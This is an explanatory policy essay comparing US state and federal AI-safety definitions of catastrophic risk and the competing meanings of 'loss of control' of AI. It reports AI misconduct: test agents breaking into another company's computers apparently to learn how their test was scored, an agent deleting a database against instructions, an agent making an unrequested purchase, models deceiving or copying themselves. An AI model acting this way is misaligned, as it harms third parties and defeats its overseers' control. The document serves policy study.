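In June 2026, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* described the dangers of advanced AI as "new national security considerations". The administration still used the term "artificial intelligence" then. On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week later he signed another order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" wherever the law allows.

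Trump stated in the order that he chose the new term because it better captures the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. The Hindustan Times, which printed the order's text in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, inferred that the change was meant to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI, and cited a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails.

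People who warn of extinction had already used "superintelligence" for the thing they feared most. Bostrom, whom Frank quotes, defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The order instead gives "Super Intelligence" the existing federal definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans have set, such as a program that recommends films. If a campaigner asked Congress to ban superintelligence, a federal official following the order could take it as a demand to ban practically all AI.

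The order has little direct legal force. It changes no statute and imposes no duties on private companies, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). But it gave Trump's science adviser until late November to propose a new legal definition. If Congress adopted one, it could change which products existing AI laws cover. Trump wrote on social media on 8 October that the White House considered anyone who kept saying "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY".

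On the day he signed the order, Trump and leaders of six technology companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* stresses that all this is voluntary. The accord names cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, dangers familiar from Seoul and from Lutnick's statement. The companies also agreed to monitor their models' alignment and to ensure that the models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. This extends the accord's concerns beyond malicious users to possible hacking by the models themselves.

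At the signing, Trump talked about a race, saying "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place. People who fear extinction would disagree, because they think everyone could lose, including whoever builds superintelligence first.

China did not adopt the new name. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries and said both sides had agreed to the term, Axios reported. The Chinese statement called the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune. Neither name indicates whether the talks will cover terrorists, accidents or machines that escape control.

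American legislators haven't consistently adopted the administration's wording either. In November 2026, members of both parties in the House of Representatives founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The name includes both "AI", which the White House had just told its agencies to stop using, and "safety", which Lutnick had removed from the institute's name. The same month, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asked for the government to have the power to stop companies from releasing "catastrophically risky" models.

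## Why do US AI bills count deaths and dollars?

The governments that met at Bletchley could leave "catastrophic harm" undefined because nobody faced a fine for ignoring their declaration. A law with penalties has to specify what companies must plan for. American legislators have mostly done this with numbers. California, New York and Illinois all define a catastrophic risk from AI as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in one incident, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage to property, in one of a few listed ways.

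A bad train crash can injure more than 50 people, so American law uses "catastrophic" for events far smaller than the ones academics use it for. Legislators could agree on the definition without agreeing on whether AI might kill everyone.

### How the numbers changed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, wrote the first of these bills, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model to guard against "critical harm", meaning mass casualties (the bill gave no number) or at least $500 million in damage. An earlier version used the term "hazardous capability" for a model's ability to enable these harms in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without the model, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024.

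New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act the following June. SB 1047 had inspired it, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025). New York's legislators kept the term "critical harm", but replaced "mass casualties" with 100 deaths or serious injuries and doubled the dollar figure. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, also used a figure of 100 people at one stage, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the figure was 50 by the time Newsom signed the bill in September 2025. The findings at the start of SB 53 mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but they don't explain why legislators chose 50.

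Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's act in December 2025. On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that adopted California's definition, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). The amendment halved the casualty threshold, but this did not necessarily make the law stricter. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

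Illinois copied the same definition into SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Later that month, three Republicans and three Democrats in Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would apply a very similar definition nationally. In October, Politico reported that Anthropic was showing legislators its own draft bill with the same two numbers.

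### The definitions compared

The current laws of California, New York and Illinois share a column in the table because their definitions are "virtually identical", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. Anthropic's draft is private, so its column relies on press reports.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | RAISE Act as passed (2025) | SB 53 (2025), RAISE Act as amended (2026), SB 315 (2026) | FRONTIER Act (introduced 2026) | Anthropic's draft (October 2026) |
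|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Imminent enumerated risk |
| Casualties | "Mass casualties", with no number | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured |
| Money | At least $500 million in damage | At least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | More than $1 billion in damage |
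| Listed causes | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model acting largely alone; comparably grave harms | CBRN weapons; crimes by a model acting with no meaningful human intervention | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft by an unsupervised model; a model evading control | Help with CBRN or cyber weapons that is not publicly available; the same crimes by an unsupervised model; a model evading control | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; a model evading its developer's controls |
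| Causation | The model causes or materially enables the harm | The developer's use, storage or release of the model causes or materially enables the harm, with a further test if another person inflicts it | A foreseeable and material risk that the developer's activities will materially contribute to the harm | Same as SB 53 | A foreseeable, imminent risk |
| Must it be a single incident? | No, related incidents count together | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
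| Exclusions | Publicly accessible information; harm from other software to which the model did not materially contribute | Harm by another person that the developer could not reasonably foresee or prevent | Publicly accessible information; lawful federal activity; harm from other software to which the model did not materially contribute; falls in share value | Same as SB 53 | Not reported |

Under SB 53, a risk must meet two tests, one for the size of the harm and one for its cause. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists them as if either were enough. On that reading, any model that might evade its user's control would pose a catastrophic risk, even if it could do no serious damage. Summaries also tend to round the casualty threshold, which is more than 50 people. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* gives it as "50 or more".

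The required link between the model and the harm has become looser. When another person, such as a terrorist, inflicted the harm, the RAISE Act as passed required that the developer's activities be a substantial factor, that the person's conduct be a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and that better design or security would have been a reasonable way to prevent or reduce the harm. SB 53 requires only that the developer's activities would contribute materially to the harm, so a model could meet the test even if a terrorist also had help from a chemist.

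Legislators also seem to have closed a loophole for public information. SB 1047 excluded harm from information an ordinary person could get from sources other than the large models it covered. *My takes on SB 1047*, a post on LessWrong, pointed out that smaller AI models already made nearly all existing information available to ordinary people. On that reading, the bill would have applied only if a large model worked out something new. SB 53 instead excludes information publicly accessible from sources other than foundation models, the general-purpose type of model behind chatbots. A company therefore can't excuse dangerous advice by showing that a rival's chatbot gives it too.

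### What the definition makes companies do

Most of the duties in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an online copy of the act, refer to catastrophic risk. The strictest apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and summarize its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

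The definition also affects what companies can say in public and how they can treat employees. A developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a company's tests showed that its chatbot could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, the company would break the law by announcing that it could not. Developers also must not punish employees who work on such risks for reporting a danger to the authorities.

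Companies have these duties before anyone gets hurt, because the definition covers foreseeable risks of harm. They also don't have to predict a number of deaths. SB 53 requires each large developer to define its own thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. A company will probably decide how much help with a virus is too much, rather than estimate whether that help would kill 45 people or 55.

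The act does much less after a disaster. The company must report it within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, misleads the public or breaks its own framework. But the act sets no penalty for the harm itself. If a model helped to kill 500 people and its developer had met all of these duties, the developer would owe nothing under SB 53. The victims' families could still sue under ordinary negligence law, which the act leaves in place and which allows a suit over a single death.

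The earlier bills went further. SB 1047 would have stopped developers from using or releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. New York's act contained the same ban when it passed, as AGORA's copy, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), shows, but the amended version, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, does not. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also omits the ban, but it will require large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028.

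In the federal proposals, the death and dollar figures could also determine whether the government may switch off a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). An order would last up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after finding again that the risk was imminent. A company that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

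The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Since a catastrophic risk is itself only a possibility of harm, this definition, taken literally, would let the secretary suspend a model because it poses a risk today of an attack several years from now. A court might well read the phrase more narrowly.

Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and would forbid every other part of the government from suspending one. In June, the US government forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both bills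 have the same casualty and dollar figures, so those figures alone are a poor guide to a bill's strength.

### Three invented cases under SB 53

Suppose a man uses one of the most advanced AI models to make a nerve agent and releases it in a crowded station. Sixty people fall ill, and all survive. The attack can count under SB 53 even though nobody died, but more than 50 of the injuries must be serious, and the act doesn't define "serious injury". If 45 of the victims spend a week in intensive care and the other 15 go home that evening with sore eyes, the attack probably doesn't count.

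Even if all 60 injuries are serious, the attack counts only if the model gave the man expert-level help and he couldn't have found substantially the same instructions in a textbook. Driving a truck into the crowd on a route the model suggested wouldn't count either, because a truck is not a chemical weapon and he would be driving it himself. If the nerve agent attack meets every condition, the developer must report it. The developer would pay a penalty only for breaking one of its own duties, for example by hiding test results that showed the model could give such help.

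In the second case, AI agents built on one of these models escape their users' control 60 times in a year, each time in a different town, and one person dies each time. SB 53 does not add up harm across separate incidents, so these deaths do not amount to a catastrophe. But the act separately requires a report whenever loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury, so the developer would have to report all 60 incidents. If 60 people had instead each used the model to plan a shooting that killed one person, the developer would not have to report any of the shootings, because the users never lost control of the model.

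The act doesn't define "incident", so the developer might also lose the argument that these were separate incidents. If one faulty update caused all 60 escapes, the attorney general could argue that the update was the incident. SB 1047 would have made that argument easier for financial losses because it counted damage from related incidents together, as the blogger Zvi explained in *Guide to SB 1047*.

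In the third case, a model acting without supervision breaks into a payments company and destroys its records, causing $700 million in damage but hurting nobody. The damage is $300 million short of a catastrophe under SB 53, although the attack could have counted under SB 1047. Even if the company's shares also lost $3 billion in value, the attack would not qualify, because SB 53 excludes such losses. The developer would not have to report the attack unless the model had deceived the developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

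The attack would still matter for planning. A model that can do $700 million in damage can probably do $1 billion, so its developer could hardly keep claiming that it posed no catastrophic risk. But if criminals had directed the model throughout, even a $2 billion attack would fall outside this part of SB 53, which covers only cyberattacks with no meaningful human oversight. The FRONTIER Act would cover some of these attacks, because it adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons that a model must not help people develop.

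The FRONTIER Act would also require developers to report a loss of control that injured nobody. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Erin Houchin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, justified this by citing an advanced AI system's escape from its developer's testing environment that week, which she called "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

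### How the numbers compare with company promises

AI companies described catastrophes in terms of deaths and dollars before legislators did. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. OpenAI adopted similar language that December. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework defined "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also uses the term "severe harm", but it gives no number and instead describes the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to give substantial help with a biological attack.

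Legislators clearly borrowed the idea of a framework from the companies. They wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. There is no similar evidence that legislators took their numbers from the companies, and the figures in the laws are much lower than the companies' figures.

| Definition | People | Money |
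|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI's severe harm (2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Bostrom and Ćirković's global catastrophe (2008) | About 10 million deaths | About $10 trillion |
| Grey and Segerie's catastrophic risk (2025) | About 800 million affected | None given |
| Extinction | Everyone, about 8 billion | None given |

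The casualty threshold in California's SB 53 is about 200,000 times lower than the one in Bostrom and Ćirković's book, and the dollar threshold is 10,000 times lower. The gap between SB 53 and OpenAI's definition is smaller but still large. An attack that killed 300 people would be well above SB 53's threshold but well below OpenAI's.

The numbers differ partly because they serve different purposes. Bostrom and Ćirković were defining a subject for scholars, so they could leave smaller disasters to other books. A state senator would find it hard to tell voters that a company need not plan for an attack that kills 300 people. Companies originally used their definitions to decide when to hold back a model. Holding one back is expensive, so they had a reason to reserve the word "catastrophic" for rarer events. Anthropic's draft bill combines a low threshold with strict conditions. The harm can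 be hundreds of times less costly than in the company's 2023 example, but the risk must be imminent and a judge must agree.

Lower thresholds also don't mean that the states demand more than the companies had promised. A supporter of the RAISE Act told the International Association of Privacy Professionals that "we're holding them to even less than what they promised" (*NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor’s desk*). SB 53, for example, omits the companies' promise at Seoul to hold back models that exceeded their own risk thresholds, though a company that wrote this promise into its framework would have to keep it.

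### The case for numbers

The first advantage of a number is that a court can apply it after an attack by counting the deaths and adding up the repair costs. This advantage is limited because most of the duties apply before an attack. A judge would then have to decide whether a risk was "foreseeable and material", and the number would help little. Even after an attack, lawyers could argue about what counts as a "serious injury" or an "incident".

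The numbers also let people support a bill without believing that AI could wipe out humanity. Someone who dismisses talk of extinction could still agree with these arguments for SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act. Wiener called SB 1047 a "reasonable, light-touch bill" that dealt with the risks of "any powerful technology", as Fortune (2024) reported. Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the state senate, compared it to the safeguards people would expect from any company "working on a potentially dangerous product", according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*.

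CalMatters lists a mixture of supporters for SB 53, including the Service Employees International Union, the Little Hoover Commission (a state oversight body), and groups that fear AI could go rogue. The union could want companies to publish their safety plans without sharing that fear.

Supporters can also point to backing from both parties. Illinois's senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5, according to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* (2026). Democrats held 40 of the 59 seats, so at least 12 Republicans must have voted for the bill. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act were evenly split between the parties. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led them, said it would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk" and keep the United States ahead in AI. His Democratic colleague Suhas Subramanyam called the situation a "four-alarm fire". Neither mentioned extinction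 when they announced the bill.

It is hard to tell how much the numbers affected these votes. SB 1047 also had a dollar figure, and it passed California's Assembly by 41 votes to 9, according to the count Fortune (2024) gave that day, but Democrats dominate the Assembly and Newsom vetoed the bill. The later laws have more exact numbers, but they also dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models. Companies and cautious legislators probably cared more about the removal of the ban than about whether the definition mentioned 50 people.

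### The case against numbers

The simplest objection to the numbers is that they are arbitrary, but most legal limits are arbitrary to some extent. Nobody can show that 51 injuries are a catastrophe and 50 are not. A driver one mile an hour over the speed limit is likewise hardly more dangerous than a driver at the limit, but police still need a limit. Legislators also made an odd change in SB 53. They halved the casualty figure from 100 to 50 but left the dollar figure at $1 billion, which raised the damage treated as equivalent to one casualty from $10 million to $20 million. Legislators gave no reason for the change in the act's findings.

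A more serious objection is that nobody can forecast harm this precisely. The death toll from a nerve gas release depends on the wind and on how soon ambulances arrive. A company testing a chatbot can't know these things, but it can find out whether the chatbot gives correct instructions. This is a good reason to let companies set capability thresholds, as SB 53 does, but a company may set them too high. The public then has to rely on auditors or state officials to notice, and California, unlike Illinois, doesn't require an independent audit.

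Someone who fears extinction can object that a threshold of 50 is far too low. SB 53 would cover human extinction if a single incident with a listed cause brought it about, but would treat it the same as a gas attack that seriously injured 51 people. The company would have the same duties and face the same maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Legislators could therefore pass the law without asking whether the risk of extinction needs stronger measures, such as an international limit on AI development.

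The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem. It would require the largest developers to have a licensed outside organization assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of both. A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction would weigh far more than the same chance of 51 injuries. But the bill's definition doesn't specify whose lives to count. An assessor who accepted Bostrom's calculation about future generations would find hardly any benefit large enough to justify the risk, while one who counted only living Americans might approve the model.

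The opposite complaint is that the thresholds are too high to catch ordinary harm. SB 53 would not help any of the four people and institutions in Kamala Harris's London speech. The man who lost his health insurance, for example, is only one person, and the harm to him comes from none of the listed causes. eWeek reports a related criticism, that such laws can miss generative AI from smaller companies in high-risk settings. A hospital could use a small company's model to decide which patients to treat first, and several could die as a result, but the act would not apply. Supporters can fairly answer that medical and discrimination laws exist for these cases, though those laws protect people only if they work.

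Many opponents of the bills cared less about the numbers than about what companies would have to do. Critics of SB 1047 feared that it would stifle innovation, startups and open-source projects, according to SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics*. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

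Numerical thresholds also don't stop people from calling a law vague or misreading it. According to Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, critics considered the act "overly broad" and its definitions "far too vague". The critics had a point about phrases such as "increased risk of critical harm", which helped determine what companies must report. But the article misstated the casualty threshold as 100 million people, when the act said 100.

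## What does "loss of control" cover?

California's SB 53 uses the idea of losing control of a model both in its definition of catastrophic risk and in its duty to report even a single injury. The two uses differ greatly in scale, and the law never defines loss of control.

Other documents do define loss of control, but their definitions differ on how bad it must be, how long it must last and who must lose control.

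### Rival definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, counts a situation as loss of control only if AI systems are operating outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This excludes the ordinary misbehavior of current systems, such as a chatbot that told a user it could blackmail him. The 2025 edition instead required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that this wording left it unclear whether a situation counted if people could regain control, but only with great difficulty and expense. The 2026 definition includes such situations.

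*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still has the phrase "no clear path to regaining control".

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to comply with the AI Act, defines loss of control much more broadly. Its definition covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and doesn't require the loss to last. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, repeats this wording in a sample company policy, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025). According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the code requires companies to always assess four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

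Taken literally, the EU's definition covers incidents that have already happened. Stix and colleagues give two examples in which the user could not reliably direct the AI. An AI coding system deleted a company's entire database although its user had told it to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought a product when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest one.

Stix and colleagues doubt that the EU meant to include such cases. Their better argument is that the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must significantly affect the EU market, and one deleted database does not. They also argue that published scenarios about loss of control all describe much bigger disasters. That is weaker evidence, because people who write scenarios as warnings have little reason to describe minor incidents.

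A bill by two US senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, defines loss of control more broadly still. Its list of what counts includes any AI system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". Only the last item on the list mentions harm to humanity, so a chatbot that answered in English after its operator told it to use French could arguably count.

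In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) define loss of control as a situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system's behavior.

The table applies these definitions to one invented event, in which an AI agent breaks into another company's computers and its developer stops it a few days later.

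| Definition | Whose control? | Must control be hard to regain? | Does the break-in count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Anyone's | Yes | No |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Humans' | Yes | No |
| EU code of practice | Humans' | No | Yes if read literally, probably not if it must affect the EU market |
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | The developer's or user's | No | Only if the model could foreseeably have caused a catastrophe |
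| SB 53, incident reports | Not stated | No | Only if somebody died or was hurt |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Designers' or operators' | No | Yes |
| Uuk and colleagues | Developers' | No | Probably |

### How the Playbook grades loss of control

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous behavior, published their Playbook in November 2025. They worried that officials were writing rules about loss of control without agreeing on what it was. The Playbook grades events by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing). Stopping the harm doesn't require undoing it, which they compare to stopping a row of dominoes halfway through its fall without standing the fallen ones back up.

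They distinguish three grades:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is easy to contain. The deleted database is an example.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is hard to contain, but people eventually manage it. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People finally take the systems offline, although the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.
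- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible. The main example is human extinction.

The grades came from a literature review in which Stix and colleagues searched 130 works for detailed scenarios that fitted at least one of the definitions in the EU code, the senators' bill, the 2025 safety report and the earlier Singapore Consensus. Most of the works didn't contain the phrase "loss of control". They found 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were specific enough to estimate what the disaster would cost. Four of the 12 end in extinction. The rest are two pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure, a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.

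The researchers used cost to measure both severity and persistence, because worse disasters usually cost more and so do longer ones. They took half of the estimates from existing research and made rough calculations for the others. They then converted each cost in dollars to a score:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A disaster that costs $1 scores 0, and one that costs $550 trillion scores 100. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion, which scores about 62. Stix and colleagues based that line on a 2011 US government assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted the figure for inflation. The least costly of their 12 scenarios cost $30 billion and scores about 71, so none of them counts as a deviation. They concluded that experts don't use "loss of control" for small events,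 including anything AI had done by 2025.

The upper line, between bounded and strict loss of control, is less exact. Stix and colleagues wanted it to mark an existential catastrophe, but they found no figure for one in the literature and drew the line only as an illustration.

A bigger problem with the method is that the researchers used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence. Every scenario therefore gets the same score on both, and the graph's two axes show only one measurement. The researchers admit that severity and persistence aren't always equivalent, but think they are close enough for these 12 scenarios.

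A loss of control can be permanent without being severe. Suppose an AI program copied itself onto thousands of computers and then did nothing except use a little electricity. If nobody could ever delete the last copy, people would have lost control of the program permanently, but none of the three grades describes this case. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, separates permanence from severity better. According to the paper, cases in which people can never regain control "will not always lead to extinction or catastrophe", though most would probably make the future worse.

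The need to put a price on each outcome also affected which ones appeared on the graph. Stix and colleagues point out that extinction is fairly easy to price because everyone dies, but they left out human disempowerment because its effects are so uncertain.

### Differences that the phrase hides

"Loss of control" can mean that a company loses control of one model while people still run every army, parliament and power station, or that humanity as a whole loses control. The EU code starts at the small end, with "a model". The 2023 pause letter warned of "loss of control of our civilization", and Stix and colleagues set their upper threshold at the point where humanity loses control over its future altogether.

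The phrase doesn't indicate how long the loss lasts either. A developer who switches off a runaway agent after an hour has lost control for an hour. In aviation, the phrase can mean that a plane has left its intended flight path, which a pilot may be able to correct. An engineer may therefore take it to mean an emergency, while a reader of the safety report takes it to mean a loss that is close to irreversible.

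People can also lose control without any resistance from AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they can no longer oversee it. Its chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind. The *Singapore Consensus* covers both and adds that people could deliberately release AI systems that pursue their own goals.

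Suppose a ministry follows an AI system's advice on welfare payments because its officials no longer have time to check it. The system never disobeys anyone, so a test for deception would find nothing wrong. Chin notes that AI companies' tests of dangerous capabilities typically cover sudden loss of control, not this gradual kind. A system could pass all of these tests even if nobody at the ministry could oversee it.

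AI might also escape control because of a malfunction. Stix and colleagues expect malfunctions to occur occasionally even if researchers learn to give AI systems exactly the right goals. California's legislators also listed loss of control among the catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", in findings that Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) quotes.

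Finally, a developer can lose control of a model that somebody else still controls. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model and ran it on its own computers, the model might obey the service's every order. The developer could no longer steer it, but the safety report's definition would not apply, because it covers only AI that nobody controls. The remedy for theft is better information security, while a model that resists its overseers calls for research on how to make AI trustworthy.

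The EU code uses one technical term for both problems. According to *AI Act Documents*, an online copy of the code, "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" means that a model or an unauthorized person has accessed or moved the files that make up the model. Companies must report either case within five days. The code also lists AI models as possible insider threats, alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies.

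### Why the phrase gained ground

Before the Bletchley summit, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed "misuse, loss of control and societal harms" as the risks the summit would discuss. Governments have since found "loss of control" much easier to adopt than "extinction". A government can support human control without taking any position on whether AI might kill everyone. The phrase appears in EU and California rules and in a bill by a Republican and a Democrat. In 2023, China's government called for AI to remain under human control.

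Experts who disagree about extinction can also use the term "loss of control", whereas a report on extinction risk would have had to address their disagreement first. The safety report records that some experts consider extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

"Loss of control" describes a mechanism that engineers can work on. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting where companies use AI, which tools it has and what it may do without asking. For example, an agent that compares insurance plans doesn't need the authority to buy one. Computer security specialists have long applied the same rule to human employees, and they can apply it to AI without first estimating how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

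People who work on dangerous technology already use the phrase "loss of control", but Stix and colleagues found that it has no common meaning across industries. In the car industry it can mean a skid, in cybersecurity a leak of personal data, and in the nuclear industry either a runaway chain reaction or missing radioactive material. In defense it can mean that an enemy has taken over a weapon, so a general who hears "loss of control of AI" may well think first of an enemy taking over the system.

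The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that people in AI policy still often treat loss of control as "closer to science fiction". The institute expects loss of control to develop gradually and wants officials to watch for early signs.

### How much can researchers test?

Researchers can test for some of the abilities an AI system would need to escape control. This suits officials such as Lutnick, who wanted his center to focus on "demonstrable risks". Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of eight such abilities, including deceiving people, resisting shutdown and copying itself to other computers. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured the right thing, whether it covered the whole ability and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

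They judged six of the eight properties "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards danger but has serious flaws, not that the danger is unlikely. Deception had the most evidence, although it was often unclear whether a model was pursuing a goal or following a pattern prompted by the researchers' instructions. Only two studies covered self-copying, and they contradicted each other. The evidence leaned slightly against situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested.

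The safety report reached nearly the opposite conclusion on this last point, stating that models now regularly identify tests as tests. Uuk and colleagues' conclusion depended on how strictly they scored the studies, and they worried that a model might only be repeating facts about itself from its training data. They looked only at models from before mid-2025. Careful reviews can therefore disagree even about one of the more measurable parts of loss of control.

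None of the 19 studies scored well on whether its results would hold in the real world. Some never could, because responsible researchers can't let a dangerous model try to escape onto the internet. The lead authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter, so their cautious verdict is unlikely to come from hostility to the idea.

### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, "loss of control" came to cover real incidents. That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, without anyone's authorization. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* puts the number of agents at 700 and reports "a sharp rise in such loss-of-control incidents" that year, but gives no count of the incidents.

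According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July. The company discovered about a week later, on 20 July, that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. METR, which investigated separately, thought the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored. Such an ordinary goal is less frightening than gaining power or avoiding shutdown, but the agents still took serious, unauthorized actions to pursue it.

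The incident supplies some of what the laboratory studies lacked, because the agents broke into real computers that belonged to somebody else. It also makes parts of the safety report out of date, since its contributors wrote in February that researchers had mostly seen rudimentary forms of the relevant abilities in laboratories. But the attack started in a test of hacking skills, where agents are more likely to hack than in ordinary work such as answering a customer's email, and a single incident can't show how often such attacks happen.

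Whether the incident counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. It does under the senators' bill, and arguably under the EU code. It does not under the safety report's definition, because OpenAI regained control within weeks at most and without extreme cost. Under the Playbook, it was only a deviation unless the damage reached about $1.4 billion.

### The costs of the phrase

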